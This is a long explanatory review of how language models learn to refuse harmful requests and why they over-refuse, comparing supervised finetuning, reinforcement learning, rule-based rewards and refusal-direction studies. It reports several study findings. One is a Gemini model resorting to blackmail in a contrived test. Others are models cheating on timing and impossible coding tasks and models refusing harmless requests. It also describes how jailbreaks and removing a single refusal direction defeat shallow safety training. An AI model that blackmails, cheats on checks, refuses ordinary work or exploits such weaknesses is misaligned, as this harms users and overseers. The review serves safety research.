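A model may begin an answer with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and then explain how people usually do the harmful thing. A dataset of good refusals contains no such answer, so SFT can teach the model to stop after the apology only by showing it refusals that end properly. SFT also makes the apology more likely, which the bad answer also starts with. In RL, the model produces the bad answer itself, the judge scores the whole answer 0, and the update makes that answer less likely. DPO can also make harmful answers less likely, but only those in its fixed dataset, which may not be the ones the model currently tends to give.

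RL can also use prompts that nobody has written a reply to. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI ran RL on about 6,700 safety-related conversations, which they found and labelled with an automatic moderation model. Some ended in an unsafe request, and others ended in a request that only looked unsafe, such as one to classify harmful text. The safe requests matter because a model trained only on harmful prompts could earn full reward by refusing everything. With a judge to score replies, a developer can add a newly discovered attack to the training prompts without first writing the ideal answer.

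This assumes that the judge correctly identifies harmful answers and good refusals. Most work on harmlessness since 2022 has gone into building that judge.

### People as judges

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the most direct method. Crowdworkers talked to a model that offered two replies at each turn. In some conversations, they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply, and training treated that reply as the rejected one. A reward model learned from both sets of choices, and RL then trained the policy to produce replies that the reward model scored highly.

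The two kinds of data often conflict, because the safest reply to a dangerous question is often the least helpful. Labelling instructions can also be incomplete, which leaves annotators to follow their own habits. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, people ranked replies to users who mentioned self-harm, and some preferred replies that gave an American suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. Fixing such a mistake usually means collecting new data or relabelling what exists.

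Dai and colleagues avoided part of the conflict by having crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so the workers didn't have to decide which mattered more. The workers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For an example prompt about how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal that warns of the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness.

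### A limit on harm

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $r$. The harmlessness rankings train a separate cost model $c$, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Its loss also includes the safety labels, so that harmful answers get positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. In effect, this part of the loss uses the Bradley-Terry formula to compare each answer with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. By this formula, an answer with a cost of 2 is harmful with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 88\%$.

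RL then maximises helpfulness while keeping the expected cost below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le d$$

Gradient methods can't handle such a condition directly. The usual solution, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes out, is to turn it into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier. Leaving out the KL term, the policy is then trying to maximise

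$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\,\big(c(x,y)-d\big)\big]$$

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating $\lambda$. The simplest update for $\lambda$ is $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}[c]-d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size. While the average cost $\mathbb{E}[c]$ is above the limit $d$, $\lambda$ rises and training penalizes harm more heavily. When the average cost drops below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more again.

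The multiplier works as an exchange rate, since one point of cost cancels $\lambda$ points of helpfulness. Suppose that a full answer to a harmful request has helpfulness 2 and cost 3, and a refusal has helpfulness −1 and cost −2. For a harmless request, the full answer has helpfulness 2 and cost −2, and the refusal has −1 and −2.5, because even here the cost model finds refusing slightly safer. The combined scores $r-\lambda c$ are then:

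| $\lambda$ | Harmful request: answer | Harmful request: refuse | Harmless request: answer | Harmless request: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | −22 | 15 | 18 | 19 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the model does best by answering both requests. At 1 it does best by refusing the harmful one and answering the harmless one, as intended. At 8 it does best by refusing both, because a tiny difference in cost outweighs three points of helpfulness. A developer who fixes the weight in advance must find the useful range by trial and error. An adjustable weight rises only until the average cost meets the limit, and Dai and colleagues found that it balanced the two aims better than a fixed one.

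However, the limit applies only to the average cost. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero despite one very harmful answer. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every answer, but they limited the average because RL can't easily guarantee anything about all possible answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method doesn't formally guarantee that even the average stays within the limit, and adds a statistical test meant to ensure this with high probability. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), other successors put conditions on the whole distribution of costs or replace RL with a version of DPO. That paper's method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies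 the trade-off while the model is writing.

### Written principles and detailed rules

*Constitutional AI*, by Bai and colleagues, uses a language model to judge harm by written principles, and it begins with a supervised stage. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful prompt, usually by complying. It is then given one of the principles, criticises its answer against it, and rewrites the answer to remove the harm. Finetuning on the rewritten answers produces a model that already declines many harmful requests, which is the starting point RL needs. In the RL stage, the reward model learns from the probability that the AI judge gives each option in a comparison, so a verdict of 55% to 45% counts for much less than one of 95% to 5%.

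Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what harmful means. A company that runs a chatbot usually has a more detailed policy, covering both what to refuse and how to phrase the refusal. Their alternative, rule-based rewards, turns such a policy into a reward in four steps:

1. The developers sort requests into categories and assign each category a type of response. They used a brief refusal, a gentler refusal for cases such as self-harm, and full compliance.
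2. They break each type of response down into yes-or-no statements about the answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's values".
3. A language model acting as grader reads the prompt and the answer and estimates the probability that each statement is true.
4. A formula gives these probabilities weights and adds the result to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

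The total reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where each $\phi_i$ is a number derived from the grader's probabilities and $w_i$ is its weight.

Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2 points to instructions for a bomb and −0.8 to a short, polite refusal that includes an apology. The weights added to these scores are −4 for complying, +1 for refusing, +0.5 for apologising and −1.5 for judgemental language. The instructions then total −2 and the refusal 0.7. A refusal that lectures the user instead of apologising, and gets −0.5 for helpfulness, totals −1. RL would therefore teach the model to refuse without lecturing.

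Mu and colleagues had a model write answers of known quality for each prompt, then fitted the weights so that the totals ranked those answers in the right order. For a request that deserves a refusal, the model might write one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer that complies. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine their instructions to the grader. Sparrow, an earlier system that also used rules, needed more than 14,000 conversations annotated by people.

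The method needs a capable grader. The smallest model that Mu and colleagues tried judged the statements correctly 44% of the time, worse than chance, while the largest did so 94% of the time.

The F1 score used to compare the methods combines safety and usefulness, and is low if either is low. A perfectly safe model that refused 15% of harmless requests would score about 92 out of 100. Rule-based rewards scored 97.1, training for helpfulness alone 95.8, and human feedback 91.7. Human feedback scored lowest because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests, not because it left the model less safe. But the ranking depends on treating a needless refusal as about as bad as a harmful answer, which few people would accept if the harmful answer were instructions for a weapon.

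### Reasoning about a written policy

With rule-based rewards, only the grader is given the safety policy, not the model being trained. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., OpenAI, December 2024) teaches a reasoning model the policy itself, so that the model can reason about how it applies before answering.

The supervised stage starts with a prompt and the text of the relevant safety policy. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer, and a judge model with access to the policy filters out poor attempts. The developers then delete the policy from the prompt and finetune on the remaining prompt, reasoning and answer. To predict reasoning that cites a policy it can't see, the model has to learn what the policy contains and when it applies. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly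 describes the aim of most such methods as making the model respond as if the prompt contained a safety warning.

In the RL stage, the model answers prompts without being given the policy, and a judge that has the policy scores the answers. OpenAI hid the model's chain of thought from the judge because rewarding the reasoning directly could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good but hides what it is doing.

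The quality of the supervised examples still depends on the model that writes them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) used strong reasoning models to teach weaker ones and found that larger teachers gave harmful answers to fewer of the training prompts. The survey describes several successors that also finetune on safety reasoning, some without RL. One study it covers found that simple reasoning made models about as safe as more elaborate reasoning.

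### What developers disclose

These papers show how a harmlessness reward can work, but not which rewards shape the leading assistants today. Companies now publish mostly descriptions of the behaviour they want. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to release such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

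OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, "an interface, not an implementation". It explains that the Spec tries to leave out the exact training recipe, which may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. The Spec contains hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, and defaults, which they can. A hard rule forbids helping someone make a bomb. The October 2026 version groups the guidance under five values, including minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring new methods for teaching these values and will share results later.

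OpenAI also says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can lag behind new versions, can accidentally teach behavior that contradicts it, and can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in unfamiliar cases. OpenAI considers deliberative alignment helpful here but "not a complete solution".

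Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says that Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's Model Spec emphasises principles and rules of action. He thinks the October update widened this difference. Neither document sets out the reward used in training, so readers can check whether a model refuses what its developer intended, but can't tell how it learned to refuse.

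Google (2026) writes in its responsibility update that it uses both SFT and RL to align its models with its content safety policies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about one of its more than 90 pages to model training. A public summary of the training data for Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, mentions instruction tuning data, RL data and human-preference data in a single sentence. Stanford CRFM, a university research centre, marked Google's methods of acquiring data as "not disclosed" in its *Google Transparency Report*, partly because Google introduced its list with "for example", which leaves open whether the list is complete.

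More detailed figures come from Scale AI, which sells training data and has an interest in showing that such training works. Its *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (1 December 2026) describes safety training for NVIDIA's open Nemotron models. In one project, Scale used RL to teach a model to decline requests for profiling, such as guessing which job candidates are foreign-born. The model declined 8% of these requests before training and 59% after. It also declined 54% of such requests in two areas absent from the training data, tenant screening and enforcement, and still completed 99.8% of similar but lawful tasks. The run took 27 processor hours and cost about $186.

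A starting refusal rate of 8% is favourable for RL. If every prompt had that rate, about half of all groups of eight responses would contain a refusal. Even after training, the model complied with about four in ten profiling requests. Scale also built the test.

For dangerous requests, such as help with planning an attack, Scale used SFT followed by DPO on a different Nemotron model. With reasoning switched on, SFT alone lowered the model's risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without making it refuse more harmless requests. The later stages lowered the score to 15.3, but the model then refused 12.5% of harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, up from 8.0% before training. Because Scale used different methods for different risks and models, we can't tell from its results whether refusal depends more on RL or on the supervised stage.

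## Does safe behaviour come from reinforcement learning or from the supervised stage?

One way to find out is to test a model after the supervised stage, before any reinforcement learning. Researchers at Google DeepMind did this with two Gemini models in 2026.

### Gemini without reinforcement learning

For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, published in June 2026, the researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, and finetuned them on Gemini's own mixture of supervised data. They then compared these SFT-only models with the production versions, whose training also includes RL. The tests covered:

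- how often a model answered harmful requests unsafely, and how often it refused harmless requests that only looked harmful
- which choice it made in alignment dilemmas, and whether it noticed that it was being tested
- whether it broke ethical constraints when a task put it under pressure to perform
- how often it cheated when asked to speed up an algorithm, with a timing script it could not edit as the measure of success
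- how often unwanted behaviours appeared in its reasoning and answers on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users

The SFT-only models scored much like the production models throughout, which the researchers had not expected. They conclude that pretraining and SFT cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and they plan to concentrate future safety work on the supervised stage. They also warn against applying the result to other model families and say it may change in future versions of Gemini.

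The cheating result is perhaps the most surprising, since people usually blame RL for cheating. Here, pretraining and supervised examples alone produced about as much cheating as the full training did.

One reader of the post suggested that Google may just be bad at safety RL, in which case we can conclude little from the result about what good safety RL could do. Another asked how much of the effect comes from pretraining alone. The comparison can't show this, because both models in each pair share the same pretraining, but pretraining may matter a good deal. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) disputes the common assumption that pretraining produces a neutral model whose values come from later stages, and argues that pretraining on what people write about AI can make models more or less aligned.

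Similar averages can also hide differences. Two models may each answer 5% of harmful requests unsafely and fail on different ones.

### The same pattern in smaller models

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) had already found something similar in open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At many points during training, they asked the models the same 550 questions about contested topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

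SFT changed the answers early and strongly. On immigration, finetuning a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Finetuning the same model on the Alpaca dataset barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. These shifts match the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The datasets' creators wanted to teach models to follow instructions and taught these opinions unintentionally.

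The researchers then trained the finetuned models on human or AI preferences, using PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. They report that this caused "minimal to no" change in values, but on climate change, PPO raised support by 20 points and SimPO by 27, both more than the 15-point shift that they count as an effect of SFT on Alpaca.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to standard datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style and length and rarely in opinion. A reward learned from such pairs does little to change a model's opinions. To test this explanation, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points. PPO, the only one of the three methods that samples new answers during training, still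 moved the model by two points at most. The researchers attribute this to PPO's KL penalty, and weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

So a finding that RL changed little can reflect the reward or the penalty, and need not be a limit of RL itself.

### Why deleting bad examples fails

Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that when SFT causes an unwanted trait, deleting the examples that show it often works surprisingly poorly.

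The researchers studied three traits of SFT-only Gemini: it sometimes expressed distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, it doubted that the year was 2026 when summarising documents from that year, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. To find the source of these traits, they compared Gemini's training with that of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show them.

They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's supervised data and finetuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the source of the answers. One run used the original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Another used answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and further runs used answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

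The model still blackmailed and doubted the date when it was trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not when it was trained on Olmo's original answers. The prompts and the base model were the same, so the difference must come from the answers. Across teachers, a student's score tended to rise and fall loosely with its teacher's, but students doubted the date less and blackmailed more than their teachers did. Distress, however, depended on the prompts and hardly at all on the teacher.

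The researchers then looked for the examples that caused these behaviours. About 7% of the prompts led to an answer that mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for all the others was enough to produce date confusion, and swapping the two sources removed it. But when the researchers dropped the prompts about dates and kept Gemini's answers everywhere else, the confusion stayed. Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 5% of prompts that involved role-play.

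When examples of a behaviour are deleted, the model seems to learn from the teacher's remaining answers instead, and these may contain milder forms of the same behaviour. Replacing the deleted examples with another teacher's answers gives the model something different to learn. Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, were enough to increase blackmail.

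The researchers considered subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data because both started from the same initial parameters. That explanation doesn't fit here because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different parameters. The researchers could not determine whether the model infers a whole character from the examples or just generalises from mild cases.

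### What the teacher learned first

These experiments change what the original comparison can show. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been through RL before it wrote answers for the student. If a teacher learns a habit through RL and then writes the supervised examples, the student can acquire that habit without RL. Google DeepMind concludes that once a teacher has a behaviour, for example through RL, passing it on is easier.

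Invented refusal rates for harmful requests show how far this could mislead.

| Who wrote the supervised examples | Refusals without further RL | Refusals with further RL |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher that never had RL | 40% | 90% |
| A teacher that had RL | 88% | 90% |

RL adds 50 points in the top row but only two in the bottom row, where the examples are good because an earlier model went through RL. A developer who tests only models from the bottom row may wrongly conclude that RL does almost nothing.

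Good examples also limit how much RL can teach the model, because once it refuses nearly every time, it produces few groups of answers that GRPO can use.

The Gemini result therefore shows that RL added little to these scores at the end of this process, but Google may still have needed RL elsewhere to reach them. The teacher experiments do not prove that Gemini's safe behaviour came from RL. They traced two unwanted quirks, and all the teachers had been through RL, so there was none without it for comparison.

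### Rewarding good character

In the same month, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which gives evidence that RL can change a model's safety a great deal when the reward targets safety. They wrote descriptions of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model turned these into realistic conversations in twelve fields, each with its own criteria for a good answer.

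One test conversation shows the intended effect of the new training. A user plans to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a sedative, while home alone, and asks only for calming films to watch. The comparison model lists films. The model with the new training warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urges the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist about tapering off, and then suggests films.

The two models had the same starting point and the same amount of RL. The new conversations made up 5% of one model's training data, while the other had only OpenAI's standard RL data. The model trained with the new conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety, honesty and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

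In another run, the new conversations were only about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it avoided cheating 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the standard model. Training on every field except health and science also improved answers about health.

The improvement came from the new reward rather than the new conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model trained with the beneficial-trait reward improved significantly on seven.

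This control may also help explain the Gemini result. If Gemini's RL mostly rewarded correct and helpful answers, safety scores could have stayed where they were after SFT. Google says it also uses RL for content safety, but it has not disclosed how much or with what rewards, so this explanation is a guess.

### Harder to corrupt

The OpenAI team also tried to undo the training by telling each model to play a medical adviser who gives misleading guidance. Across five health and mental-health tests, the standard model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the beneficial-trait model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt that asked for careful medical advice helped both models equally, so the new training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

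Next they finetuned models on bad medical advice, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas as well. The scores changed as follows:

| Test | Model with no RL | Model with beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Compliance with the Model Spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |

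The damage to medical answers was similar, but much less of it spread to other behaviour. However, this time the comparison model had undergone no RL. The difference might therefore come from what the RL rewarded, or any long RL run might make a model's behaviour harder to change. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that separating the two explanations needs further work.

Both models in the main experiment were trained with RL, so the experiment doesn't show whether SFT on good answers to the same conversations would have worked as well.

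### Leaving out one stage at a time

Ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, compare the stages more directly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, which is useful for an ablation because safety data first appears in the SFT and RL stages that follow. According to the paper's ablations, the supervised examples provide "a strong prior" for safe reasoning, and RL refines it.

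Even here the stages are not fully separate. The judge that supplies the reward in RL also selects the supervised examples, so some of its feedback reaches the model through SFT. OpenAI kept both stages in its next method. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses SFT to instil the right initial behaviour and makes its main changes to the reward in RL.

*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) measures how much each stage improves the safety of a model that handles both images and text. Under three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, the original model responded safely 43.9% of the time on average. RL alone raised this to 81.6%, SFT alone to 90.2%, and the two together to nearly 100%. Most of RL's shortfall seems to come from one attack, on which RL alone reached 59.5%, compared with 90.5% for SFT alone and 97.0% for both. The SFT examples had shown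 the model how to check a draft answer against a policy and revise it, which a model trained with RL alone may rarely have done.

RL can add little protection against attacks beyond what SFT provides. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned from its own failures as an agent. After SFT alone, attacks on it succeeded 57.2% of the time. Adding RL that rewarded only safety lowered this to 55.2%, and the full method, whose reward also accounted for usefulness and over-refusal, lowered it to 54.0%. The paper nevertheless concludes that both stages are necessary.

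*Beyond SFT* (2025) favours RL more strongly. Its RL-trained reasoning models were safer in nearly every category of harm than models finetuned on STAR-1, a published set of safety examples. But that comparison covers only one dataset, and the paper's supplementary results suggest that the effects of safety SFT vary with the quality of the examples.

### Teaching traits without RL

Google DeepMind used Gemini 3 Flash to test whether SFT can produce the kind of broad improvement that OpenAI got from RL. The researchers started with a short list of positive traits and generated documents describing Gemini as having them. They trained the model on these documents before SFT, a step known as midtraining. They also generated conversations in which Gemini demonstrated the traits, and added these to the usual supervised data.

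The finetuning conversations were single-turn requests for advice on difficult matters, but the tests were quite different. In one, a user developed a delusion over many turns and pressed the model to agree. In others, the model had tools and faced a conflict between its goal and its ethics, or an automated auditor pressed it increasingly hard over five turns. The researchers report that finetuning instilled the traits robustly, even in these unfamiliar situations, so wide generalisation is not unique to RL.

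Midtraining was harder to get right. It was much better than SFT at teaching the model to name the desired traits when asked about important values. But the first midtrained models didn't reliably show those traits in conversation, and for weeks the researchers got no positive results. Midtraining also often damaged the model's other abilities.

The conversations had side effects too. To teach one trait, the researchers wrote examples in which the model asks the user to clarify a vague request. Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?". An RL judge could give such a reply a low score as soon as the model produced it. With SFT, the researchers had to find the pattern in the data, and they built a separate program to look for similar patterns.

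They also tried a version of DPO that used answers lacking the trait as the rejected answers. It was sometimes slightly better than SFT but harder to keep stable, and they decided it wasn't worth the trouble. They did not compare SFT with on-policy RL.

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe all three Google DeepMind studies as part of an effort to improve the alignment of production Gemini models. For that purpose, it may not matter where a good trait came from as long as SFT can pass it on, but it matters more to a developer who has no well-behaved teacher model to copy.

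### An experiment that would separate the stages

Researchers could replace the invented refusal rates in the table with measured ones. They would collect two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a teacher model trained with RL and the other from people or a teacher model trained without it. They would finetune the same base model separately on each set, then measure refusal rates in three copies of each resulting model: one with no further training, one given ordinary RL for correctness and helpfulness, and one given RL with a safety reward.

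Let $B(t, r)$ be the safety score with teacher $t$ and RL treatment $r$. The amount inherited from the teacher's RL is then roughly

$$B(\text{RL teacher},\ \text{none})-B(\text{plain teacher},\ \text{none})$$

and the amount that safety RL adds without such help is

$$B(\text{plain teacher},\ \text{safety RL})-B(\text{plain teacher},\ \text{none})$$

Assuming that a teacher trained with RL wrote much of the supervised data, the Gemini study compared $B(\text{RL teacher},\ \text{Google's RL})$ with $B(\text{RL teacher},\ \text{none})$. It measured neither difference. The two teachers in the first difference would need to be about equally capable. Otherwise, that difference would also include the effect of better-written answers.

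One more copy should get SFT on its own best answers, chosen by the judge that supplies the safety reward. If it matched the copy with safety RL, the safe behaviour would come more from the judge's feedback than from the training method. Finetuning every copy on the same bad medical advice would then answer the question the OpenAI study left open, because the copies with ordinary RL would show how much resistance comes from RL of any kind.

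Pretraining still makes it hard to tell which stage produced the safe behaviour. Recent web text contains many answers written by chatbots that had been through RL, so a base model may have learned some of their habits before SFT begins. A base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release would largely avoid this problem.

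## What does a model learn when it learns to refuse, and why does it refuse harmless requests?

A model's tendency to refuse is stored in its parameters, whichever stage of training produced it. Researchers have looked for it in open models, whose parameters anyone can download and examine.

### A direction for refusal

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in space, so a consistent difference between the activations for two kinds of text is a direction in that space. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controls refusal. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was removed, and strengthening it made them refuse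 harmless ones, such as a request to list the benefits of yoga.

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included help with crimes, questions with missing information, tasks that a chatbot can't do, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Each category had its own direction. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

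Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests, and its refusals of harmless ones rose along with them. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. One made it stress that it isn't human, another made it reply with brief confusion, and others made it warn about the law. Joad and colleagues then broke the activations down into simpler features and found a small core that all kinds of refusal share, plus many features tied to a particular tone or subject. They make no claim about larger models.

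Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate, so a model that helps with a dangerous request may still have recognised the danger. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes earlier experiments that found one direction in a model's activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the other still marks the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the kind of marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and found that the activations there signal harm more clearly as a harmful answer gets longer.

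Safety training may mostly strengthen a tendency to refuse that models acquire in pretraining. Joad and colleagues cite work in which base models already refused many harmful requests, and in which refusal directions from chat models also worked in base models.

### Refusal in the first few words

Once a language model has begun a refusal, it usually continues it, even without safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested base models that had no safety training on 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but to only 2.1% when each answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had learned in pretraining that text that begins with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions.

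Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by changing only the opening of a reply. Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of these models with the base versions, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. Their predictions, compared by KL divergence, differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. The chat version of Llama 2 began its reply to 96% of the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

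RL does little to correct this, because it scores only what the model writes. If a model starts to comply with a certain request one time in 10,000, a hundred groups of eight answers have only an 8% chance of including such a start. The model therefore gets almost no practice at stopping after it has begun to comply. SFT has a similar gap, since people don't naturally write examples that start to help with a crime and then stop.

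*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives another reason why training concentrates on the first tokens of a refusal. Once those are in place, the model already predicts the rest well, so the later tokens contribute little to the gradient. SFT's push on a token with probability $p$ is $1-p$, which is 0.99 for an opening "I" with probability 0.01, but only 0.05 for a later word with probability 0.95. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports the same concentration with SFT, RLHF and DPO, so it isn't peculiar to RL.

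Such shallow learning is fragile. People who can change a model's parameters can undo most of its refusal training at little cost, and finetuning on harmless data sometimes weakens that training by accident. Other attacks use only the prompt. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it bases this on Qi and colleagues' 2024 findings.

Training can extend refusal beyond the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues finetuned a model on examples that begin harmfully and then return to a refusal, which made it more robust to several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead changed the order of training by running DPO in stages. Between the 20th and the 100th token of an unsafe answer, its models suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as models trained with standard DPO.

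### Backups for refusal

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that disabling a single direction was enough to stop most refusals. The other directions involved in refusal did not work as backups. All six kinds of jailbreak they examined weakened this same direction, in one case by 83%.

They therefore trained models to have real backups. Their program finds the direction a model currently relies on to refuse, disables it, and finetunes the model to refuse without it. It repeats this for up to ten rounds, keeping all earlier directions disabled. After this training, disabling all ten directions in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 let only 1% of harmful requests through.

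Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, attacks succeeded an average of 28% of the time before this training and 1.6% after it. With four other defences, attacks succeeded between 2.1% and 11.1% of the time, and the difference between this training and the best of those defences was not statistically significant.

Coalson and Hong report that the models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests, averaged over two tests. Compliance was about 97% on ordinary instructions but lower on the safe questions in XSTest, which pairs safe questions that sound dangerous with unsafe ones of similar form. Compliance with these safe questions fell in four of the five models, and on average from 92% to 80%, even though the training data included other XSTest questions. In one model, it fell from 72% to 46%.

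### How harmless words become warning signs

A harmful request consists mostly of harmless words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. The phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but a training example pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate refusal with any part of it. The researchers call the harmless parts refusal triggers.

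To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep the rest. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely". They then finetuned a version of Llama 3 that had rarely refused anything before. It refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests before training and all of them after SFT on refusals alone.

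Developers normally mix in harmless examples to prevent this. With 80% of the weight on general instructions and answers, the model still refused 71% of the cleaned-up requests. The rate fell as the researchers reworded the requests to resemble the harmful originals less:

| Version of the request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed, other wording kept | 71% |
| Light paraphrase | 71% |
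| Some details dropped | 64% |
| Only the general aim left | 45% |

A model that had learned to detect harmful intent would have answered all four versions. This one was reacting partly to resemblance.

To remedy this, Xue and colleagues use the cleaned-up requests themselves, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless training examples. Training with 248 of these matched examples reduced refusals of harmless requests far more than training with about 22,000 general ones. The finetuned Llama model refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems with the general examples and 1% with the matched ones. On OR-Bench, a test made of harmless requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones, refusals fell from nearly 100% to 59%. The model also became slightly less safe, answering between 2% and 8% of harmful requests on three tests, up from at most 1.4%.

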